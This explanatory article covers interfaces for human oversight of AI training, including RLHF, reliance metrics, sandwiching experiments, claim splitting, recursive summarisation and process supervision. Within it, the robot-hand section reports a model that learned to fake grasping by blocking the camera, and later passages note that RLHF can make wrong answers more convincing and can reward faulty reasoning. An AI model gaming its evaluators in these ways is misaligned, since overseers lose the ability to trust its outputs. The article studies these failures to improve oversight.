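# Interfaces for human oversight of AI training: what evaluators are shown and whether it helps

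## How human judgements enter AI training, and what evaluators can be shown

Companies train chatbots, coding agents and other AI systems partly on human judgements. An evaluator (also called a rater, labeller or annotator) judges something a model has produced, and the training process then adjusts the model towards what evaluators judged to be good. Evaluators work through an interface that displays the output, lets them enter a verdict, and usually includes instructions.

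An evaluator can probably judge a limerick from the finished text alone. That usually isn't enough for a 3,000-line program or a literature review with ninety citations, which someone can read attentively and still have little idea whether it is right. Interface designers have therefore started showing evaluators more, such as the model's working, its sources, another AI's criticisms, or a log of what the model did. These are all intermediate output, which means anything a model produces on the way to its final answer, or an AI produces about that answer, that an evaluator can inspect. In some experiments this extra material helped people judge better, but in others it made them more confident and no more accurate, so anyone who builds such an interface has to test it.

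### From one judgement to a trained model

The best-known way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce the outputs that a second model predicts people will prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) begins with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Raw models can't do this reliably. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then produced fragments of web text about online gambling and plant breeders' rights.

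Once the developer has a usable model, they sample outputs from it. A language model picks each word partly by chance, so sending the same request twice produces two different answers. Suppose the request is to explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. An evaluator reads answers A and B and picks A. The system records the request, both answers and the choice, and the evaluator moves on to the next pair.

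Once enough of these records have piled up, the developer uses them to train the predictive model, called the reward model. It takes a request and an answer and returns one number, a score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp r(x, A)}{\exp r(x, A) + \exp r(x, B)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers $A$ to $B$. The reward model's scores for the two answers are $r(x, A)$ and $r(x, B)$. A score can be any number, and the exponential function, exp, converts it to a positive one, so the fraction always lies between 0 and 1.

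The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. (This is much as in chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.) Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the response the evaluator picked. If the evaluator picked A, the penalty is 0.31 if the formula had given A a 73% chance, but 1.31 if it had given A only 27%, and the larger penalty leads to a bigger correction.

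The final step mostly doesn't involve the evaluator. The language model answers many new requests, the reward model scores every answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Earlier researchers had tried this idea on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari video games. They used a reward model in place of constant human feedback because a learning system of that kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to watch in full. With the reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

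However, the judging had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, using a simulated evaluator, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Lambert calls it a proxy at best and warns that training can over-optimise it, pushing the score up after the real quality has stopped rising. Some errors also come from the human judgements themselves. The reward model's training data records which answer won but not why, so a choice that an evaluator made because a mistake was out of sight looks the same as a well-founded one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that evaluators choose at random 10% of the time.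 This accounts for slips and lapses of attention, but not for a mistake that every evaluator makes because the screen hides the same thing from all of them.

### Who does the judging now

Roughly 50,000 people used the platforms where contractors give feedback to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news article on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the size of the traffic along with a security lapse in which it had left its filters against biological weapons switched off on those platforms.

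An exchange isn't a judgement, so these numbers can't be used to work out how many comparisons went into training. The Next Web adds that the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, as well as rate a fixed set of answers. Some of the exchanges were red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

Human evaluators no longer make all the judgements that training depends on. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the collection of methods that turn a raw language model into a product. A newer part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the result without human preferences, such as whether a maths answer matches the known answer or code passes its tests. Human preference training remains for what such programs can't check, which Lambert characterises as style and subtle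 preferences that are hard to quantify.

AI systems do part of the evaluation work. Lambert's book covers AI feedback, where a language model makes the comparison instead of a human evaluator; constitutional AI, where the AI judge works from a written list of principles; and rubrics, which are grading criteria for one particular request. These methods change where human judgement enters training more than they remove it. People still have to choose the principles and check, on a screen, whether the AI judge's verdicts are any good.

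### The screen

The standard screen for judging a language model has the user's request at the top and two answers below it, side by side. The evaluator clicks the one they think is better. Many versions add a button for a tie or a scale for how much better the winner is.

Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though a mark out of ten would carry more information. People use scales differently, and one person's scoring may drift over an afternoon. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons also did much better than one trained to predict exact scores. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

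Other forms of judgement exist, and an interface can offer several of them together. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, built a configurable research interface for studying them, aimed at systems that act in an environment, such as a robot or a game player. The evaluator sees recordings of episodes, an episode being one complete attempt at a task, and can respond in five ways:

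- rate an episode with a slider, which the experimenter can set to anything from good/bad to a fine scale
- rank episodes by dragging them into order
- correct an imperfect attempt, by specifying a better action or (with a physical robot) by pushing the arm to where it should have gone
- demonstrate the task from scratch
- describe what matters, for instance by highlighting an important feature of the scene or marking a desirable end state

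Language models have rough equivalents. Editing a flawed answer is a correction, and writing the ideal answer oneself is a demonstration.

RLHF-Blender converts each piece of feedback into a common format that records what the feedback was about, its type, who gave it and when. This lets one kind of feedback be used as another. For example, a correction can be treated as a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original, and the Bradley–Terry formula then applies as before.

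Demonstrations are limited by what people can do themselves. Few people can show a many-jointed robot how to move, and many can recognise a good proof that they could never write. Metz and colleagues also say that the quality of feedback might vary with the type of feedback, the task, the stage of training, the evaluator's knowledge and the effort involved. They built the tool largely because, as of 2023, researchers had done little to measure these effects with real people.

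### The 2017 interface and the robot hand

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a simple interface that played two video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to pick a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". The system counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers. A typical decision took three to five seconds. The instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore anything outside it. For the Atari tasks, contractors first had to play the game themselves for five minutes, because short clips often made no sense to someone who had never played it.

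Even at this scale, what the evaluator saw made a large difference. The reward model learned much less from single frames than from clips, and matching the clips' results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Even so, the system never got past the first level of the game Q*bert with real human feedback, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game were too confusing to evaluate.

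Video clips can't show evaluators everything that matters in a task. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, so a robot loses points for straining its joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty because evaluators can't see torque in a video and their preferences could never have reflected it. That was a fair choice for an experiment, but in a real deployment the joints would still wear out.

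OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes the best-known failure from this work. A simulated robot was being trained to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a single camera. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot learned this because evaluators approved of what looked like grasping, the reward model learned to score that appearance highly, and nothing in the training process distinguished a real grasp from an apparent one.

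OpenAI fixed the problem by changing what evaluators saw. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to judge depth and see that the hand was nowhere near the object. A second camera would presumably have worked too. Neither fix requires changing the learning algorithm, because the evaluators had the right goal in mind and lacked only information about depth.

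But the white lines only help evaluators judge depth, and someone had to notice the trick before anyone could think of drawing them. Noticing it is fairly easy with a robot hand, because any researcher can look at the hand from another angle. Text can't be checked that way, and researchers have since found that RLHF can make a language model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who judge them.

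### What an interface can add

Several kinds of intermediate output might help an evaluator judge a written answer, and one invented case can illustrate them all. A tenant uploads a 90-page lease and asks whether she can move out early. The model answers that she can, with 60 days' notice and no penalty. The evaluator has to judge this answer without having read the lease.

The interface could split the answer into three claims: "She can leave early", "the notice period is 60 days" and "there is no penalty". Each would get its own verdict, so the first two couldn't obscure an error in the third.

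The interface could show the reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote before its final answer. The trace might contain an unchecked assumption, such as that clause 14 overrides clause 9. Seeing it can lead the evaluator straight to the weak step in the reasoning, but the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

A third option is to show evaluators evidence. The interface puts the wording of clause 14 next to the claim about notice, so the evaluator can compare the two without searching through 90 pages.

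Evaluators can be shown a criticism of the answer, such as "The answer ignores the exit fee in clause 22," written by a different AI system or another copy of the same one. An AI that helps the evaluator in this way is called an assistant, to distinguish it from the model being judged. The assistant's criticism may be wrong, so the evaluator has two AI outputs to check.

If the model worked as an agent, using software tools, there is also a log of its actions. The log might show that the model searched the file for the word "termination", opened two pages and did not open the annex. The final answer could be the same whether the model had read two pages or all ninety.

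Lastly, the evaluator could look at other samples from the training run. Twenty answers about other leases, half from last week's version of the model and half from today's, might show that the newer version tells nearly every tenant that leaving is free. Each answer could look reasonable by itself, so the evaluator would need to compare them to see the pattern.

All of this takes time to read, and much of it comes from an AI that can be mistaken. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts an AI's output or advice that is wrong, and under-reliance when someone rejects or ignores output or advice that is right. Suppose clause 22 is actually about pets. An evaluator who marks the answer down for the missing exit fee without opening clause 22 has over-relied on the assistant. Another evaluator, who has seen three bad criticisms that morning and dismisses a fourth that is correct,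 has under-relied on it.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated suggestion replace one's own checking, and experimenters have found it in many kinds of work. It is a habit, whereas over-reliance is an error on a particular case, and the habit can go unnoticed while the assistant keeps being right. A display that makes evaluators trust the assistant more will tend to reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so their average accuracy may hardly change even though the mistakes that reach the reward model are completely different.

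## Testing whether an interface improves oversight

Asking evaluators whether a display helps is a weak test, because it can raise their confidence without raising their accuracy. To measure accuracy, a team needs outputs for which it already has a ground truth, meaning the answer it treats as correct. That can come from experts, an exam's answer key or, if the outputs are code, running them.

### Setting up the comparison

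Suppose a team has built a fact-checking assistant and has 300 statements that experts have marked true or false. One group of evaluators judges the statements without help, a second sees the assistant's verdicts, and a third sees only the sources the assistant found. The team also scores the assistant's own verdicts, because without that score the team can't tell whether the evaluators improved on the assistant or just copied it.

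The team should assign evaluators to displays at random. If evaluators choose for themselves, the careful ones may all end up in one group. A cheaper design gives every evaluator each display in turn, but people improve with practice, so the team has to vary the order across evaluators.

Tests of an interface should measure accuracy and separately count false alarms, where an evaluator marks a correct output as wrong. Suppose evaluators check 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Unaided, they catch 11 of the errors and wrongly flag 8 good answers. With an assistant that criticises everything, they catch 18 errors and wrongly flag 24 good answers. A team that counts only the errors caught would conclude that the assistant helped, although overall accuracy dropped from 83% to 74%.

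Time matters because a display that doubles the time per item halves the number of judgements the same budget pays for. Measuring confidence requires a separate question on the screen. Evaluators who report being 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time, and if a display makes them more confident but no more accurate, they will probably stop checking too soon.

### Accuracy when the assistant is right and when it is wrong

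An overall accuracy figure is an average over two quite different situations:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times a_{\text{right}} + (1 - p) \times a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of items the assistant gets right, $a_{\text{right}}$ is the evaluators' accuracy on those items, and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is their accuracy on the rest. If the display shows the model's own reasoning and there is no separate assistant, $p$ is the share of items the model gets right.

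The numbers in this table are invented. Display A might show a confident verdict with an explanation, and display B a few quotations from sources.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall, p = 0.8 | Overall, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Display A | 92% | 45% | 82.6% | 73.2% |
| Display B | 82% | 75% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Display A looks better than display B when the assistant is right on 80% of items. At 60%, A is worse than unaided judgement, while performance with B has hardly changed. The two displays tie when the assistant's accuracy, $p$, is 0.75, and A falls below unaided judgement when $p$ is under about 0.64.

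Both columns describe the same screen and differ only in the assistant's success rate. That rate also depends on the items, so a team that tests on easy questions and then moves to hard ones can go from the first column to the second without noticing. The team should report all three quantities so that anyone with a different $p$ can redo the calculation.

In real data, the "no help" row will vary across columns because questions the assistant gets wrong are often hard for people too. The fair comparison for display A's 45% is therefore the unaided score on the same questions, which might be 60% rather than 75%.

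A good assistant also makes $a_{\text{wrong}}$ difficult to measure. If the assistant is right on 90% of items, 100 judgements include only ten where it is wrong, and people's accuracy on those ten is uncertain by roughly 30 percentage points either way. Researchers can include extra items that the assistant gets wrong and apply the realistic $p$ afterwards. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used an assistant that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. However, people who see an assistant fail half the time may start to distrust it, which would change both accuracies.

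### Why voting doesn't repair shared errors

Teams often ask several evaluators to judge each item and take the majority verdict. With five evaluators who err independently, each with accuracy $q$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

If five evaluators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 41% of the time, and with 25 such evaluators this falls to about 31%.

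This changes the choice between the invented displays. Suppose five people use each display and, within each column of the table, err independently. At $p$ = 0.8, voting raises A's accuracy from 82.6% to about 88% and B's from 80.6% to about 94%, which puts B ahead. At $p$ = 0.6, A rises only from 73.2% to 76%, while B rises from 79.2% to 93%. Voting helps A less because its evaluators tend to be misled by the same bad verdicts and so err on the same items, whereas B's errors are scattered and mostly cancel out.

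Real evaluators share errors even without an assistant, because some statements are hard to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), majority voting raised fact-checkers' accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%, whereas five votes with independent errors would have given about 90%.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem, because AI judges can make the same errors as each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors.

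Such figures come from a formula for the effective number of voters, which *Odds Law* (2026) derives for a committee of $n$ members whose votes have correlation $\gamma$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters count for about as much as ten independent ones. The paper also proves that if every member has less than a 50% chance of being right in some situations, a majority vote fails in those situations however large the committee is. Display A creates such a situation whenever its assistant is wrong.

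### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of how much people rely on an AI assistant is how often their final answer matches its answer. This measure also counts people who would have given the same answer without the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also uses the switch fraction, which is how often people who initially disagreed with the AI changed to its answer. The switch fraction is still not enough on its own, because switching is good only if the AI was right.

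Schemmer and colleagues split it in two. Each participant in their experiment judged a hotel review alone, then saw the assistant's verdict, then gave a final answer. From these three answers they calculated

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, then adopted correct advice}}{\text{wrong at first, and the advice was correct}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right at first, then resisted wrong advice}}{\text{right at first, and the advice was wrong}}$$

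A low relative AI reliance (RAIR) means under-reliance on the assistant, and a low relative self-reliance (RSR) means over-reliance. Someone who always obeys the assistant has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

In the experiment, 100 people saw only the verdict and 99 also saw the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without these highlighted words and 38.9% with them. RSR was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. So the highlighting reduced under-reliance without clearly increasing over-reliance. Average answers to the trust questionnaire were nearly identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, even though their behaviour differed. This is a good reason not to use a questionnaire as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

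Newer experiments show why it is useful to measure reliance on correct advice separately from rejection of wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off, in which explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR.

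*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to separate two possible causes of a poor result. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Telling evaluators how often the assistant is right might fix the first problem, but it won't help them spot which verdicts are bad. For that, they need to see something on the screen that looks different when the assistant is wrong.

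RAIR and RSR require people to answer first without advice, and committing to an answer may change how they treat the advice when they see it. If the real interface will show the advice immediately, the team should also test it that way. The accuracy formula still works in that test because it doesn't need a first answer.

### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

A person and an AI show complementarity, or synergy, when they do better together than either does alone. To show this, a study must score the person, the AI and the pair on the same task. Augmentation is a weaker result, in which the pair does better than the person alone.

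*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23).

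The results depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
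| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to override the AI. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI performed together. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks with a fixed set of options, and most evaluation work is of this kind. Pairs seemed to do better on tasks such as writing, though that gain could have been due to chance.

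Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update on generative AI, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) had AI agents search the literature and extract the data, with small human checks. This produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so most of this newer literature provides no evidence about complementarity. This time, studies with AI explanations did show larger gains over people alone, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

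Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular interface will perform. The 2024 analysis also found signs that journals favour studies in which the pair beats the person alone, so the true benefit of assistance may be smaller than the published estimate.

Keeping a person involved can make sense even when the person and AI together perform worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the pair should be compared with people working alone, and that people may be worth including if they prevent rare errors with severe consequences. Much AI oversight probably fits this description. When it does, the team should measure those rare errors directly, since they barely affect average accuracy.

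### Sandwiching

All of this assumes that the team knows the right answers. Oversight is hardest when evaluators don't know them, such as when they check a proof they couldn't have written. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to study this situation safely. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts then grade the results.

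As an example, Cotra asked whether a group of people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting doctors or medical texts. Everyone may one day be in the same position with more capable AI, but in this test doctors can find the mistakes.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early, simplified version of this test. They replaced the experts with answer keys, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, which wasn't enough time to read the story.

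The screen had a chat window on one side and the question on the other, with four answer choices and a five-point confidence scale. The interface did not automatically send the question to the model, so participants had to decide what to ask. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's context but left the text visible to participants, so they could ask again and look for contradictions.

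| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than either people alone or the model alone. Their confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the reading task. This brought confidence closer to accuracy on the reading task, but on the exam questions confidence exceeded accuracy, and the average gap between the two doubled from 6 points to 12.

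These results rest on four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had hired five for each, but removed the best one because that person outscored the model without help, and the sandwiching design requires participants who do worse than the model on their own. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, feedback that nobody overseeing a truly superior system would have. They presented the experiment as a proof of concept and did not claim that chatting with a model is an adequate method of oversight.

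A larger follow-up, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It began by re-examining the 2022 transcripts. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Participants may have used their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy would produce a good score without any real checking, and would stop working once the model knew everything the participants knew. Hard questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that participants did this.

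Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, which few of them could answer unaided. A language model got 75% right by itself. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They all saw answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model that was again right 75% of the time, and half also saw its suggestions for what to check. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without scored 74%. Another ten people, who had web search but no AI, scored 73%. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones.

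Researchers still use the sandwich design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people who may lack software expertise steer a model, and experts who were not involved then judge how well the result matches what those people wanted. The design works only on tasks where experts are still better than the model, and there are fewer such tasks every year.

### Weak points of these tests

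Natural errors are scarce and take experts a long time to find, so many teams plant errors themselves, but these are often too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into psychology papers, and AI systems found the initial versions so easily that the test was useless. Making the errors harder required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a key quantity was calculated, because noticing that something is missing is much harder than spotting something odd. Researchers also can't count false alarms unless someone checks every complaint that doesn't match a planted error, because the original papers may have had faults too.

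*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a more careful approach for a study with human participants. The researchers had an AI write plans containing a specified type of error, such as one that could arise from misreading the task, and then inspected the plans by hand. Even so, different tasks contained different types of error, so the type of error might explain a difference in results between tasks. A sensible check is to include some natural errors and see whether the displays rank in the same order.

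Small samples are a problem because the effects are small and good tests are expensive. Recchia and colleagues calculated that they needed 106 people to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points. At $17.50 per question, that meant nearly $90,000 in basic pay. A team that tests a dozen evaluators for an afternoon can detect only a very large effect. Giving each person more items helps less than it seems to, since even 1,000 judgements from ten people depend on those people's habits.

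Participants may not resemble the people who will use the interface. Most experiments recruit crowdworkers for an hour or two, while professional evaluators may use the same interface for months and either learn its assistant's weaknesses or stop noticing them. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

Pay and instructions may matter too. In the first wave of Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people with the extra suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than people without them. The researchers then added a $15 bonus for most correct answers and changed the instructions. The difference disappeared in the second wave, though that wave was also smaller. A team should test with its own evaluators, on their usual pay and instructions, and repeat the test once they are used to the display.

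## Splitting long outputs into parts an evaluator can check

One way to show an evaluator a long output is to cut it into short parts and ask about each part separately.

### One false claim, shown whole and then split

Suppose someone asks a model how the Great Fire changed London, and a page-long answer includes this paragraph:

> The Great Fire began in a bakery on Pudding Lane on 2 September 1666 and destroyed about 13,200 houses and 87 parish churches. Londoners rebuilt in brick and stone, following Christopher Wren's plan of broad, straight avenues, and Wren also designed the new St Paul's Cathedral.

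One of these claims is false. Wren drew up such a plan, but the city never adopted it and rebuilt mostly along its old streets. An evaluator could easily miss the error because the claim appears between two true ones in the same sentence and seems plausible to anyone who knows that Wren designed St Paul's.

A split display would show the same paragraph as a list:

1. The fire began in a bakery on Pudding Lane.
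2. The fire began on 2 September 1666.
3. The fire destroyed about 13,200 houses.
4. The fire destroyed 87 parish churches.
5. Londoners rebuilt in brick and stone.
6. The rebuilt streets followed Wren's plan.
7. Wren designed the new St Paul's Cathedral.

The evaluator now has to judge claim 6. It is short enough to paste into a search engine, which would probably show in a minute whether it is true. An evaluator who still can't tell can mark that one line as unsure, which is more useful than a vague doubt about the whole paragraph.

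Judging seven claims separately takes longer than giving one verdict on the whole answer, and each claim adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and the interface fails any answer with a rejected claim. A fully correct answer with seven claims then fails 19% of the time, and one with 40 claims fails 70% of the time. The team therefore needs a rule for combining verdicts, such as a second check on every rejected claim, and should measure accuracy on whole answers.

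### What splitting hides

Suppose the answer also said that London had no more major plague epidemics because the fire killed the rats. A program might split this into "the fire killed rats" and "London had no major plague epidemic after the fire". An evaluator could reasonably accept both. The doubtful part was the word "because", which is now in neither claim. (The fire hardly touched the crowded suburbs where the plague had been worst.)

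Evaluators who check each part separately can also easily miss contradictions, since page 2 and page 9 may each look fine alone. They can easily miss omissions too. An answer about chest pain that never mentions calling an ambulance might contain only true claims, which leaves the evaluator no line to reject.

Tone, coherence and balance are also properties of the whole text. An explanation made up of true sentences is still bad if they are in a bad order. A display that splits a text into parts should also let evaluators see the original and give an overall verdict.

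### Summarising a book from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels by splitting the work into small tasks. Overseeing summaries of whole books directly is very slow. Their evaluators took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

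The procedure worked like this:

1. A program cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. An average book gave about 200 passages.
2. The model summarised each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the joined text.
4. The process repeated, usually for two more rounds, until one summary of the whole book remained.

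The result is a tree, with passages at the bottom and the book's summary at the top. Evaluators judged one node at a time. They read the text the model had summarized, either a passage or a batch of lower-level summaries, and picked the better of two new summaries of it. They looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and judged each summary relative to its length so that longer ones wouldn't automatically win. Reading a bottom-level passage took about 2.5 minutes, and each comparison of its summaries took another 1.5. The choices were then used to train a reward model in the usual way.

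Evaluators compared each summary only with its direct input, not with the book. If a lower-level summary named the wrong murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the name counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked evaluators to consult the original text when the input was confusing, but their models could take in only about 2,000 tokens, and consulting the text would have made the evaluators' task harder.

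The test used 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Ratings of the full-book summaries were also clearly lower than ratings for any of the individual tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating at each level. A team that looked only at the ratings for individual tasks would have overestimated the system.

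Some of the errors began in the lowest-level summaries, which the model wrote from single passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was a marriage proposal. An evaluator who saw only the same passage would have had little chance of catching the mistake. Other errors were omissions. For example, a summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. Clues in a mystery are also easy to omit, because each may look too minor to include until the ending shows that it mattered.

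Training on the upper levels didn't help much either. Models trained only on the first branch of the tree did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. This may be because evaluators agreed with each other less when they read less coherent summaries, which probably made the judgements at the upper levels noisier.

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree, but evaluators still can't read 200 novels a week. A team that builds a tree for evaluators should let them trace facts in the top summary back to the original passage, which Wu and colleagues note is often possible for isolated facts. The team should also pay a few people to judge some complete outputs against the complete source, since that is how the accumulated errors were found.

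### Marking each step of a solution

A worked solution to a maths problem is already divided into steps. In process supervision, evaluators judge each step, while in outcome supervision the training signal depends only on the final result. The experiments below used short solutions with one step per line, which are much easier to mark than the free-form reasoning traces of current models.

Outcome supervision can reward bad reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly gave 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

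In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of school-level problems, evaluators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The system then labelled every earlier step correct and every step from the mistake onwards incorrect.

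To use a small budget well, the researchers chose problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and had people mark three solutions to each. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the qualifying test. After removing unreliable data, the researchers had 1,560 marked solutions.

| How the model learned | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| From its own attempts that reached the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
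| From human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From human-written solutions, with a reward model trained on final answers choosing the output | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human-written solutions, with a reward model trained on step labels choosing the output | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from full solutions hardly changed how often the model's answers were right, but it reduced faulty reasoning. The two reward models performed about equally well, allowing for noise in the reasoning figures. The reward model trained on final answers matched the step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

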